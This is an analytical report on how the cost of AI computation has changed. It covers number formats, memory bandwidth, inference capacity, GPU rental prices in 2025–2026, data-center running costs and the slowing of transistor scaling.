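NVIDIA's real chips show this effect less strongly, because tensor cores kept improving after they were introduced. The FP16 speed of tensor cores was 8 times the FP32 speed of ordinary cores on the V100 and 30 times on the B300. But FP16 speed grew by 43% a year from the V100 to the B300, compared with 68% a year from the P100, which had no tensor cores. The lower figure may be the better guide to the next decade, unless chip designers find another improvement as valuable as tensor cores.

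The "FP32" trend in the same study also changes format. From the A100 on, it uses tensor-core speeds for TF32, a format with the range of FP32 but only about the precision of FP16. Del Sozzo and colleagues treat TF32 and FP32 as the same for simplicity. On the B300, tensor cores run TF32 at about 1,125 trillion FLOP/s, 15 times the speed of true FP32 on ordinary cores. Counting TF32 as FP32 makes the speed increase from the P100 to the B300 106-fold instead of 7-fold.

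They argue that the two kinds of core should be combined because AI developers run their matrix multiplications on tensor cores, so a trend that omits tensor cores or tracks them separately misses most of what those developers gained. This is a good reason to use the combined trend to measure past gains, but not to forecast future ones.

### Counting bits as well as operations

Total processing performance, or TPP, is an attempt to compare chips across formats. US export controls use it to decide which AI chips need a license. It multiplies speed, without sparsity, by the number of bits:

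TPP = peak trillions of operations per second × bits per number

The H100 scores about 15,800 in both FP16 (989 × 16) and FP8 (1,979 × 8). Switching to a format with half the bits and twice the speed doesn't change the score, so TPP removes the easiest way to make a chip look better. The official measure is a chip's highest score in any format, which is 339 for the P100 and 56,000 for the B300 (in FP4). That 165-fold gain averages 76% a year, or 17-fold every five years, which is slower than Huang's law.

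TPP assumes that an operation's value is proportional to the number of bits it uses, but there is no deep reason why it should be. If a model runs as well in FP8 as in FP16, switching to FP8 doubles the work an H100 can do but leaves its TPP unchanged. If a calculation needs FP16, the B300's TPP overstates the chip's value, because its FP16 speed alone would give a score of only 36,000. The remaining 20,000 points come from extra FP4 speed that the calculation can't use.

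There is good evidence that AI models can use shorter formats. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its V3 model largely in FP8 in 2024. In earlier tests on smaller models, the training error had stayed within 0.25% of a 16-bit run. In 2025 NVIDIA trained a 12-billion-parameter model mostly in FP4 on 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), and its test scores nearly matched those of an FP8 version. Both teams kept some sensitive parts of the calculation in longer formats, so the speedup for the whole job was smaller than that implied by the data sheets.

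When estimating how much computation a developer can buy today, it makes sense to measure speed in the number format the developer will use. But a forecast for the 2030s should treat gains from shorter formats as a separate term with an upper limit.

### Memory per dollar

A GPU stores a model's weights in separate memory chips next to the processor and must move them to the processor before calculating with them. The memory's capacity limits how much data the GPU can hold, and its bandwidth limits how fast the data reach the processor. Both capacity and bandwidth have become cheaper far more slowly than computation.

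| NVIDIA data-center GPUs, 2007–2025 | Growth per year | Gain in ten years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 speed per dollar | 40.8% | 31-fold |
| Memory capacity per dollar | 9.0% | 2.4-fold |
| Memory bandwidth per dollar | 7.8% | 2.1-fold |

Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the two memory rates range from about 5% to 11%, depending on the type of memory, and that both are a little under 6% for the fastest GPU of each year. High-bandwidth memory, a newer technology that stacks memory chips on top of each other, more than doubled the top bandwidth when it arrived with the P100 generation in 2016. But GPUs with this memory also cost more, so it made little difference to bandwidth per dollar.

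Work that depends on moving data, most importantly generating text, has therefore become cheaper much more slowly than peak FLOP/s has.

### Generating text on one H100

A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token it has to go through all of its weights. Take a model with 70 billion weights, stored in 8 bits each, on a single H100. The weights fill 70 of the chip's 80 gigabytes of memory, which it can read at 3.35 trillion bytes per second. For one user:

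- **Calculation:** each weight takes one multiplication and one addition, so a token needs 140 billion FLOP. At 1,979 trillion FLOP/s, that takes 0.07 milliseconds.
- **Reading the weights:** 70 billion bytes at 3.35 trillion per second takes 21 milliseconds.

The chip produces about 48 tokens per second, and its tensor cores are busy about 0.3% of the time. Doubling the memory bandwidth would nearly double the output, but faster tensor cores would change almost nothing, even at twice the speed. *Transformer Inference Arithmetic* (kipply, 2022) works through such estimates in detail and reports that a very simple model of the delay fits measured speeds well.

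The usual remedy is to serve many users at once, so that each reading of the weights produces a token for each user. By the figures above, calculation would take as long as reading the weights at about 295 users, but memory runs out long before that. To avoid reprocessing the whole conversation for every new token, the chip stores intermediate results for each earlier token in what is called the KV cache. For a model with the same layout as Meta's Llama 3 70B, the cache takes about 164,000 bytes per token at 8 bits per number, or 1.6 gigabytes for a conversation of 10,000 tokens. The 10 gigabytes left on the H100 hold six such conversations. With six users, the chip reads about 80 gigabytes per step and produces about 250 tokens per second in total.

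A B300 has 270 gigabytes of memory and the same memory bandwidth as a B200. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* list 64 trillion bytes per second for a server with eight B200s, or 8 trillion per GPU. After loading the weights, a B300 has room for 122 conversations and produces about 3,600 tokens per second, which is 14 times the H100's output, although its FP8 speed is only 2.3 times the H100's.

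The comparison favors the B300 because the model barely fits on one H100. If two H100s shared the model, they would have room for 54 conversations, and each chip would produce about 1,100 tokens per second, ignoring communication time. The B300's advantage per chip would then fall to about 3-fold. So for the same model and conversation length, the gain in useful output between the two generations can range from 3-fold to 14-fold, depending on how the operator splits up the work.

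### The Inference Performance Index

In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced the Inference Performance Index, which tries to capture these effects for inference, or running trained models. Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* compares chips by memory and communication with other chips as well as FLOP/s. The index estimates how much of a fixed workload each chip can handle relative to a GB300, so a chip that scores 0.5 can handle half as much as a GB300.

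The measured rate depends heavily on the workload. Epoch AI's main results are for agents, AI models that carry out long tasks using tools such as search engines and code editors. According to Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and hardware, agents are demanding because tool results lengthen the conversation, the model often replies with only a few hundred tokens, and the next turn repeats most of the same text. A chip that can keep the KV cache between turns avoids much of the work of processing that text again.

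The index in Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) gives the GB300 about 25 times the capacity of an H100 on agentic work, although its 8-bit speed is only 2.5 times as high. Even if a GB300 cost twice as much as an H100, it would provide more than 12 times the capacity per dollar, compared with 1.25 times the 8-bit FLOP/s per dollar. Part of the advantage comes from connections between chips. GB300s in racks that link 72 GPUs have about 1.9 times the capacity per GPU of B300s, which use the same generation of silicon but sit in eight-GPU servers.

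Epoch AI then combined the index with data on chip sales. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Neither figure measures growth in price-performance, because buyers also bought many more chips. But both figures cover the same chips and the same spending, so dividing one by the other cancels out the spending. Agentic inference per dollar therefore grew about 1.8 times as much as 8-bit FLOP/s per dollar (4.6 ÷ 2.6).

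Memory per dollar has grown slowly since 2007, but the latest generation differs from that long trend. From the P100 to the H100, FP16 speed rose about 47-fold and memory bandwidth less than fivefold. From the H100 to the B300, bandwidth rose 2.4-fold, slightly more than FP16 speed, and capacity more than tripled. These memory gains, along with racks that let more chips work together, helped agents with long conversations far more than the rise in FLOP/s would suggest.

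The 25-fold figure is a modeled estimate, but a direct test also found a large advantage. *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* (Mujtaba, 2026) reports that the GB300 performed about 20 times better than the H100's generation on Artificial Analysis's agent benchmark. The size of the gain from linking chips is less certain. Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* (2026) cites SemiAnalysis measurements showing that a B200 running DeepSeek's R1 model produced 941 tokens per second in an eight-GPU server and 4,130 in a 72-GPU rack. This 4.4-fold increase is more than twice the index's 1.9-fold increase for a similar change.

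Output also depends on how fast each user expects an answer. Nexithon Technologies reports that in one test, NVIDIA's newer Vera Rubin system produced about 48,900 tokens per second for 1,536 simultaneous requests and 804 for five. Each user received 32 tokens per second after a wait that could exceed nine seconds with 1,536 requests, compared with 161 after a fifth of a second with five. An index has to choose a point between these extremes, and the choice can change how the chips rank. EPCC's *TEAS Bench* (2026), a benchmark from researchers in Edinburgh and London, instead reports cost, speed and accuracy separately for each setup, using both rental and purchase costs. Its developers say that the cheapest chip is rarely the fastest.

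Software makes it even harder to infer a hardware trend from such results. Wing VC reports that AMD's MI355X ran one model at 192 tokens per second in February 2026 and at 3,660 in May, after three changes to an open-source program. Nexithon Technologies describes another test, in which adding a shared store of cached conversations on fast drives raised the output of an eight-GPU B300 server 3.7-fold with the same GPUs. Peak FLOP/s would not have changed in either case. Anyone who measures price-performance by tokens per dollar therefore has to rerun old chips with current software to avoid crediting new hardware with gains that came from software.

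## What buyers pay: sales, rentals and running costs

An AI chip has at least four prices. The launch price is what sellers ask when the chip comes out. The average price paid also reflects discounts, shortages and the mix of chips that buyers choose. The production cost is what the chip's designer pays to have it made. Rent is what a cloud company charges per hour, which must also cover the server, the building and the electricity.

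Most studies of GPUs since 2006 use launch prices, but sale prices, rental prices and running costs can move quite differently. In 2025 the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 91% more performance than in 2024. Yet between October 2025 and March 2026, the rent on an H100 rose by almost 40%.

### The average dollar spent on AI chips

Epoch AI's spending-weighted series covers 24 chips from NVIDIA, AMD, Google, Amazon and the Chinese companies Huawei and Cambricon. Epoch AI estimated how many of each chip the makers sold in every quarter from 2023 to 2025, and what buyers typically paid. It then divided total performance by total spending:

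performance per dollar = Σ (TPPᵢ × unitsᵢ) ÷ Σ (priceᵢ × unitsᵢ)

Here i runs over the chips and TPP is total processing performance. Weighting each chip's performance per dollar by its share of spending gives the same result. In the last quarter of 2024, taking an H100 at its 2025 price as 1, the calculation was:

- H100s and H200s: 51% of spending × 0.90 = 0.46
- GB200s, from the new Blackwell generation: 20% × 1.72 = 0.34
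- H20s, which NVIDIA made for China: 10% × 0.32 = 0.03
- all other chips: 19% × 2.43 = 0.45

These add up to about 1.29. The same calculation for other quarters shows how the average changed.

| Quarter | Spending (billions of 2025 dollars) | Blackwell's share of spending | Average performance per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 3.8 | 0% | 0.92 |
| Late 2023 | 15.5 | 0% | 0.89 |
| Spring 2024 | 26.9 | 0% | 0.98 |
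| Late 2024 | 38.5 | 20% | 1.29 |
| Spring 2025 | 42.9 | 60% | 1.96 |
| Late 2025 | 60.1 | 79% | 2.32 |

The average rose from about 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second per dollar to 1.4 × 10¹². The trend fitted to all twelve quarters is growth of 49% a year after adjusting for inflation.

The average fell slightly during 2023 because the H100's share of spending rose from 48% to 86%, displacing chips that counted as better value, including Google's TPUs. The move to Blackwell then pushed the average up. That move was nearly complete by the end of 2025, and the average rose by only 2.5% in the final quarter. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives growth of 40% a year instead of 49%, because the series is flat at first and then climbs steeply.

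Except for the H100 and H200, Epoch AI uses one price per chip for the whole period. The series therefore reflects changes in what people buy much better than changes in what they pay for the same chip. If a shortage had raised the price of a GB200 by a fifth, the average would not have moved. Export rules can also shift the average. The H20, which NVIDIA weakened to comply with US controls, offered a third of the H100's performance per dollar. It accounted for 11% of spending in early 2025 and none by the end of the year. Leaving it out raises the early 2025 average from 1.60 to 1.75.

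### Google's and Amazon's chips, and NVIDIA's margin

By this measure, Google's TPU v6e offers 5.9 times the performance per dollar of an H100, Amazon's Trainium2 offers 4.4 times, and NVIDIA's GB300, which is newer than both, offers only 2.3 times. Most of that gap probably comes from the kind of price Epoch AI uses for each chip. Google and Amazon design these chips mainly for their own data centers, so Epoch AI uses what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners. For NVIDIA's chips, it uses the sale price, which includes NVIDIA's margin.

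A margin is the share of the sale price left after production costs:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − margin)

If Google sold the v6e at a 60% margin, its price would be 2.5 times as high and its performance per dollar would fall to about the GB300's level. A 47% margin would do the same for Trainium2. NVIDIA reported a company-wide gross margin of 75% for the year to January 2025. At that margin, the v6e would score about 1.5 and Trainium2 about 1.1, both below the GB300.

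Epoch AI's choice is reasonable because it measures the cost to whoever first owns the computing power. But Google's cost per chip can't be used to estimate what other buyers would pay. Google has recently begun selling TPUs to outside customers, but the data do not yet include those sales.

The growth rate hardly depends on this choice. The same fit using only the five NVIDIA product lines that Epoch AI lists separately gives 48% a year. The v6e and Trainium2 together accounted for 5% of spending in late 2025, but if their share rose to 25%, the average would increase by about a quarter without any improvement in the chips.

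NVIDIA's margin leaves room for prices to fall without any improvement in the technology. A chip that costs $10,000 to make sells for $40,000 at a 75% margin and $20,000 at 50%. If competition cut the margin from 75% to 50%, performance per dollar would double, the equivalent of 1.7 years of growth at 49% a year. Even selling at cost would only quadruple it, and the gain could happen only once. A forecaster who expects margins to shrink should add this as a separate, limited gain. It could also take a long time to arrive, because NVIDIA has little reason to cut prices while its customers are competing for scarce chips.

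### The rent on an H100 since 2023

During the GPU shortage of 2023, customers commonly paid $4 or more an hour to rent an H100 on demand. By late 2024, small cloud companies were advertising H100s for $2 to $3 an hour. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) puts the low point for one-year contracts at $1.70 in October 2025. The one-year rate then rose to $2.35 by March 2026, although most people in the market had expected rents to keep falling as Blackwell chips arrived.

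On-demand prices rose as well. Nebius, an Amsterdam company that rents out GPUs, charged $2.95 an hour for an H100 in May 2026 and has raised its prices twice since. It announced that prices for four NVIDIA chips would change on October 1, and KSL's *Nebius hikes AI cloud prices again as demand for computing power soars*, a Reuters report, put the increases at 17% to 21%. According to TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*, the H100 went from $3.85 to $4.50 an hour and the B200 from $7.15 to $8.50. Nebius' *AI Cloud pricing* still listed the new rates in late November.

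An H100 can do at most 989 trillion FLOP/s in FP16, or 3.56 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour. At $4.50 an hour, that is 7.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. The B200's peak is 2,250 trillion FLOP/s.

| Nebius on-demand rates | H100 per hour | H100, peak FLOP per dollar | B200 per hour | B200, peak FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | $2.95 | 12.1 × 10¹⁷ | $5.50 | 14.7 × 10¹⁷ |
| Until September 30 | $3.85 | 9.2 × 10¹⁷ | $7.15 | 11.3 × 10¹⁷ |
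| From October 1 | $4.50 | 7.9 × 10¹⁷ | $8.50 | 9.5 × 10¹⁷ |

The October price increase cut the computation per rental dollar by 14% for the H100 and 16% for the B200. Since May, it has fallen by about 35% for both chips. A customer who switched from an H100 in May to the newer B200 in October would still have got a fifth less FP16 computation per dollar.

Renting on demand is also far more expensive than owning a busy chip. At 40% utilization, renting at $4.50 an hour yields 3.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, about a fifth of the figure for the $30,000 H100 that runs for four years. Renting costs more partly because the price covers everything else needed to run the chip, and partly because the renter can stop paying at any time.

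### Why advertised and actual rents differ

EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that an index of completed H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour in mid-October. The median advertised rate was $3.53, based on 36 listings from 34 providers. Nebius's rate was $4.50, well above both.

Several things make prices for completed rentals lower than listed prices. The index gives more weight to large rentals, whereas a median of listings counts small and large providers equally. Large customers also negotiate. Most GPU rental happens under contracts of at least six months, which SemiAnalysis says customers and providers negotiate privately and rarely publish. Nebius offers discounts to customers who reserve large clusters for several months.

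Advertised prices also react slowly. A provider typically sets an on-demand rate and leaves it alone for months, changing it only when too many GPUs stand idle or none are left. An advertised rate can therefore stay flat during a shortage, when customers may find nothing available at that price, and then jump. In early 2026, SemiAnalysis found on-demand capacity sold out for every type of GPU.

The same provider can charge very different rates for the same chip. Nebius rents H100s from $0.79 an hour to customers who accept that it may interrupt their work. That rate can change every 15 minutes, and it can now exceed the on-demand price because Nebius has removed the cap on it.

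| Date | Type of rate | H100 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | One-year contract | $1.70 |
| March 2026 | One-year contract | $2.35 |
| May 2026 | Nebius, on demand | $2.95 |
| October 1, 2026 | Nebius, on demand | $4.50 |
| October 16, 2026 | Completed rentals | $2.74 |
| October 12–18, 2026 | Median advertised, on demand | $3.53 |
| November 28, 2026 | Implied rental price | $2.95 |

The last figure comes from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), which doesn't name the index behind it. Trends can be measured only by comparing rates of the same type. The two contract rates rose 38% in five months, and the two Nebius rates rose 53% in about five months. Comparing the May rate with the November one would wrongly suggest that rents had not changed, because the two are of different types.

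Contract length makes an even bigger difference. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) collects the yearly revenue that data center companies earn per megawatt. SemiAnalysis equates 50 megawatts with about 24,000 GB300s, or 480 per megawatt, so these revenues can be roughly converted to hourly rates.

| Contract | Revenue per megawatt per year | Equivalent per GB300-hour |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, three to six months | About $40 million | $9.50 |
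| IREN, three years | Over $20 million | Over $4.75 |
| IREN to NVIDIA, five years | $18.2–18.7 million | $4.30–4.45 |
| Nscale's average, five years | $13.5 million | $3.20 |
| IREN to Microsoft, five years | $9.7 million | $2.30 |

The conversion is crude, since not all of these contracts are for GB300s and the companies may count megawatts differently, but those differences can't explain a fourfold range. In a shortage, customers pay a large premium for immediate capacity on short contracts. Providers accept much lower rates on five-year contracts because these protect them if rents fall and help them borrow money to build.

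### Why rents rose in 2026

SemiAnalysis attributes the rise mainly to demand for AI agents, which use far more tokens than chatbots, and partly to image and video generators. By March, buyers could hardly find an H100, H200 or B200 to rent for any length of contract, and customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online by August or September. Some companies renewed old H100 contracts at the rates they had agreed two or three years earlier. SemiAnalysis sells rental data and helps arrange rentals, so it benefits from strong demand, but the later price increases fit its account.

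Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size grows about 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens customers use grows roughly tenfold. The demand figure is uncertain because it relies on totals from Google and others that combine small and large models. Switching to smaller models could also meet part of the demand with the same chips. Even if demand grew only half as fast, it would still outpace supply and push up rental prices.

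Memory became much more expensive at the same time. SemiAnalysis estimated that contract prices in the first quarter of 2026 for the two main types of working memory in servers were on course to reach four and five times their level a year earlier. Server makers then raised their prices by more than their costs had risen, which led some cloud companies to delay or cancel new data centers.

Higher memory prices affect chips already in use mostly by reducing the supply of new ones. A company that bought its H100 servers in 2023 had already paid for their memory when prices rose, so its costs didn't change. But it could charge more because its customers had fewer alternatives.

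Nebius's price list gives a rough idea of how much of the October 2026 increase could be due to memory. Until October 2025, Nebius billed the parts of a machine separately, and the 200 gigabytes of memory that came with each H100 cost $0.64 of the $2.95 hourly total. In October 2026 it raised its rate for memory in machines without GPUs by 41%. If it raised the price of memory in its H100 machines by the same percentage, memory would account for $0.26 of the $0.65 hourly increase, or 40%. For the B200, memory would account for $0.29 of $1.35, or about a fifth. The memory rate did not change when the H100 price rose earlier from $2.95 to $3.85.

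Reports in late November suggested that the shortage was easing. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus, and brokers told the publication that some AI startups had rented more servers than they needed. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that SpaceX cut its rent for Blackwell chips from $15.50 an hour to about $11 as Anthropic returned chips. In EconoTimes' data for the week to November 28, rent for the B300 fell 5.7% to $10.85, but rents for the H100, H200 and B200 rose. A few weeks of mixed data aren't enough to tell whether rents have peaked.

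Demand may also weaken because customers need to spend less. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, notes that GPU rents rose in 2026 while token prices fell as cheap open models spread and OpenAI and Anthropic undercut each other. Use of AI surged, but growth in spending slowed sharply. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the business-spending company Ramp, told him that the heaviest users were slowing their spending fastest. If revenue per token keeps falling, AI companies can't keep paying higher rents for long unless they get many more tokens out of each chip.

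### The full cost of running a chip

Owners pay for much more than chips. The example below estimates the yearly cost of one H100 in a large data center. The $26,000 chip price is Epoch AI's estimate for 2025. The other inputs are round assumptions: $10,000 for the chip's share of the server, $5,000 for networking, a five-year life, 10% interest on half the purchase price (the average amount still outstanding), 1.4 kilowatts of power, electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, and space and cooling at $125 a month per kilowatt.

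| Cost | Per year | Per hour | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depreciation of the chip | $5,200 | $0.59 | 39% |
| Depreciation of the rest of the server | $2,000 | $0.23 | 15% |
| Depreciation of networking | $1,000 | $0.11 | 8% |
| Interest | $2,050 | $0.23 | 15% |
| Data center space and cooling | $2,100 | $0.24 | 16% |
| Electricity | $980 | $0.11 | 7% |
| Total | $13,330 | $1.52 | 100% |

Depreciation, the purchase price spread over the years of use, makes up about 62% of the total. Doubling the price of electricity would raise the total by only 7%. The estimate leaves out staff, repairs, taxes and profit, and it assumes that customers rent the chip every hour of the year. If they rent it 80% of the time, the owner has to charge $1.90 to break even.

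The assumed lifetime matters more than any other input here. The cost falls to $1.37 an hour over six years and rises to $2.15 over three. At the October 2025 rental rate of $1.70, an owner would therefore make money if the chips lasted six years but lose money if they lasted only three. Rents and lifetimes also affect each other, since high rents make it worth keeping old chips running.

A second estimate, based on the cost of a whole data center, gives the chip a similar share of the total. NVIDIA's Jensen Huang said in October 2026 that a gigawatt of AI infrastructure costs about $50 billion to build, according to Cape Fear Advisors. At 480 GB300s per megawatt, that is about $104,000 per GB300. Epoch AI's data imply that the GB300 itself costs around $42,000, or 40% of that amount. The match is only approximate, because Huang may have had newer systems in mind and his figure includes 2026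 prices for memory and servers.

Because the chip is less than half of the cost, owners gain more from doubling a chip's speed than from halving its price. Either change would double the H100's FLOP/s per dollar of chip price. Halving the price would save $2,600 a year in depreciation and $650 in interest, which would give the owner 32% more computation per dollar. Doubling the speed at the same price and power would give 100% more, because the same server, building and electricity would support twice as much computation. NVIDIA's progress has come almost entirely from faster chips, which favors owners, but these chips also use more power and so need more cooling and electricity.

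### Whether higher rents mean that costs stopped falling

Rent is the cost of providing a chip plus any premium the owner can charge because chips are scarce. In competitive markets with spare capacity, that premium shrinks toward zero or becomes negative, as it may have done for some H100 owners in October 2025. Most of the increase in rent since then seems to come from scarcity. The H100 is the same chip it was in 2022, its owners had mostly bought their servers before memory prices rose, and by March the one-year rate was more than 80 cents above the estimated cost of $1.52. The wide gap between short and long contracts also suggests scarcity.

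The rents of different chips on the same day are a poor measure of technical progress. At EconoTimes' rates for late November, a B200 costs 3.2 times as much to rent as an H100 but is only 2.3 times as fast in FP16, so a dollar rents about 30% less FP16 computation on the newer chip. In each chip's fastest format, FP4 on the B200 and FP8 on the H100, a dollar rents about 40% more computation on the B200. Renters compare chips by how useful they are, which depends partly on their memory and how quickly they run agents. If a new chip does three times as much useful work, its owner can charge about three times the rent, whatever it cost to make.

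The rise still hurts anyone who rents. A startup whose one-year H100 contract went from $1.70 to $2.35 gets 28% less computation for the same budget, and should use the higher rate to forecast what it can afford next year. Today's rents, which scarcity has pushed up, are a poor starting point for forecasting the 2030s, because high rents encourage companies to build more capacity.

Some of the increase could last, however. If memory and server prices stay high, new data centers will cost more even if finished chips are no longer scarce. Epoch AI's purchase-price series can't show whether the increase will last, because it ends in 2025 and covers only the chip, not the rest of the server. Prices of five-year contracts for new hardware would be better evidence. If they stopped falling per unit of performance even after supply caught up with demand, the trend toward cheaper computation would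 have stalled.

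## Why computation gets cheaper and what limits it

A dollar buys more FLOP/s if it buys more transistors, if each transistor contributes more operations per clock cycle, or if the clock runs faster:

FLOP/s per dollar = transistors per dollar × operations per transistor per cycle × cycles per second

The H100 has 80 billion transistors, or 2.7 million per dollar at a price of $30,000. It performs one FP16 operation per cycle for every 148,000 transistors, so each dollar buys about 18 operations per cycle. At 1.83 billion cycles per second, that is 3.3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar.

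The table splits the gains of NVIDIA's data-center GPUs in the same way, using Epoch AI's price estimates in 2025 dollars.

| Change in | P100 to H100 (2016–2022) | H100 to B300 (2022–2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 5.2-fold | 2.6-fold |
| Price | 4.2-fold | 1.3-fold |
| Transistors per dollar | 1.3-fold | 2.0-fold |
| FP16 operations per transistor per cycle | 7.2-fold | 0.9-fold |
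| Clock speed | 1.2-fold | 1.0-fold |
| FP16 speed per dollar | 11-fold | 1.7-fold |

Before 2022, most of the gain in price-performance came from design, above all tensor cores. Since then it has come entirely from more transistors per dollar. Clock speed was one of the main sources of progress until the early 2000s, but it has hardly mattered in either of these periods.

### Dennard scaling and its end

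In 1974 Robert Dennard, an engineer at IBM, worked out what happens when a manufacturer shrinks a transistor and lowers its voltage in the same proportion. If every dimension and the voltage fall by a factor k:

- k² times as many transistors fit in the same area
- each transistor switches k times as fast
- the energy per switch, which is proportional to capacitance × voltage², falls by a factor of k³
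- power per unit of area changes by k² × k ÷ k³ = 1, so it stays the same

With k = 1.4, a typical step between generations, a chip gets twice as many transistors, runs 40% faster and gives off no more heat. If the voltage stays fixed, the energy per switch falls only by a factor of k, and the same step doubles the heat.

Chipmakers followed this recipe only loosely. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, 2005) describes how the industry kept the supply voltage at 5 volts until the mid-1990s, then lowered it in step with transistor size until the 130-nanometer generation. Power per unit area still rose about 30-fold over two decades because designers raised clock speeds faster than the transistors alone would have allowed.

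The voltage stopped falling because of leakage. A transistor switches on above a threshold voltage, but a little current leaks through even when it is off. In an ideal transistor at room temperature, lowering the threshold by 60 millivolts increases this leakage tenfold. That figure depends on temperature, not on the transistor's size, so shrinking the transistor doesn't help. Lowering the supply voltage without lowering the threshold makes the transistor slower. Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) adds a second limit, the insulating layer under the transistor's gate, which leaked badly once it was less than seven atoms thick. Supply voltages have fallen only from about 1.3 volts at 130 nanometers to about 0.7 volts today.

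Designers could still fit more transistors on a chip, but they could no longer run them all faster without overheating it. They used the extra transistors for parallel units, which can run more slowly and therefore at a lower voltage. Suppose a unit can run on 30% less voltage at half speed. Each operation then takes 0.7² = 0.49 times as much energy, so two such units do the work of one fast unit with about half the power. This design needs twice as many transistors, plus some energy to divide the work and collect the results.

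GPUs take this trade much further than CPUs. This suits AI because matrix multiplication is easy to split among thousands of units, unlike many of the desktop programs in Flamm's data.

### Whether transistors still get cheaper

Manufacturers make chips on silicon discs called wafers. Making transistors smaller lowers the cost of each one only if the number of transistors per wafer rises faster than the cost of the wafer, as it did for decades. According to TechInsights' *Scaling Turns Into More-Than-Moore*, each early generation doubled transistor density, which cut the cost per transistor by 20% to 30% a year.

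Several sources say transistors stopped getting cheaper with the 28-nanometer generation of about 2011. Zvi Or-Bach reports that Milind Shah of Google told an engineering conference in 2023 that transistor cost had been flat since that generation. Or-Bach predicted this in 2014 and runs a company that develops 3D chips, so he has an interest in the claim. Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* reports that Shah's data show a small increase since 2012.

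*Defying Moore*, an article on AI chip design, gives different figures, compiled from earlier publications:

| Generation | Wafer price (12 nm = 1) | Area per transistor (12 nm = 1) | Cost per transistor (12 nm = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 nm | 1.00 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 12 nm | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 7 nm | 1.69 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| 5 nm | 2.11 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| 3 nm | 2.62 | 0.14 | 0.50 |

By these figures, the cost halved between 12 and 3 nanometers, which is hard to reconcile with Shah's flat line. The columns are also slightly inconsistent, since multiplying wafer price by area gives 0.37 for 3 nanometers instead of 0.50. But even a halving over roughly six years is a decline of only about 11% a year, and nearly all of it came before the last step.

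Whether the newest generation lowered the cost per transistor depends on which wafer prices are right. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes NVIDIA's chips, doesn't publish them. TrendForce cites one report that a 3-nanometer wafer costs around $20,000 and a 2-nanometer wafer at least $30,000, and another that a 3-nanometer wafer costs $25,000 to $27,000. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 2nm process will reportedly get another price hike* gives the gain in density as 15%. At $30,000 for a 2-nanometer wafer, the cost per transistor rose by 30% (1.5 ÷ 1.15) if the first report's 3-nanometer price is right, and changed by between −3% and +4% if the second's is.

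Costs per transistor look worse for later generations. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC could charge up to $45,000 for 1.6nm wafers* repeats a rumored price for what is probably TSMC's A16 process. At that price, an A16 wafer would have to hold 1.5 times as many transistors as a 2-nanometer wafer to keep the cost per transistor flat. Even A14, a more advanced process due in 2028, offers only about 20% higher logic density than the 2-nanometer process, according to *TSMC A14 Chips Mass Production by 2028* (2026). The density of the fast memory built into processors improves less, because its cells stopped shrinking at the 5-nanometer generation.

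*Foundry Economics in the AI Age* (Bajarin, 2026) estimates that the cost of a billion transistors on a large AI chip will rise from about $5.40 at TSMC's 5-nanometer process to about $11 at A16. One reason is that factories have become more expensive. Capacity for 50,000 wafers a month cost about $16 billion at 5 nanometers and costs $28 to $30 billion at 2 nanometers and A16. Bajarin's firm sells its proprietary model to investors, and he is more confident that the cost per transistor will rise than he is in the $11 figure.

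The cost per transistor has probably stopped falling, and it may be rising. This currently matters little for AI chips. At $5.40 per billion transistors, the silicon in an H100 costs about $430, or 1.4% of its $30,000 price. If the B300's 208 billion transistors cost $11 per billion instead of $5.40, the chip would cost about $1,200 more to make, less than 3% of its price. Buyers pay mainly for memory, packaging and NVIDIA's margin. This is how transistors per dollar doubled between the H100 and the B300 even though TSMC makes both on versions of its 5-nanometer process.

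### More researchers for the same progress

Keeping up the pace of miniaturization has also taken far more research. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, define research productivity as the growth rate that each researcher produces:

growth in transistors per chip = research productivity × number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates the number of researchers by dividing the research spending of 30 chipmakers and 11 equipment makers by the wage of highly skilled workers. Between 1971 and 2014 this number rose 18-fold, while the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling every two years. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year.

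The factor by which research grew depends on whose research is included. It is 8 if each company's spending is weighted by its share of semiconductor patents, and 26 under a broader definition. For Intel and AMD alone it is 352, but this mostly reflects Intel's own growth, since Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to the word "harder". Chips are about 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, so the latest doubling added far more transistors than the first and unsurprisingly took more people. This is a fair point about what counts as one unit of progress, but it makes no difference to forecasters. They need to know whether exponential growth can continue without exponentially growing research budgets, and in this industry it never has.

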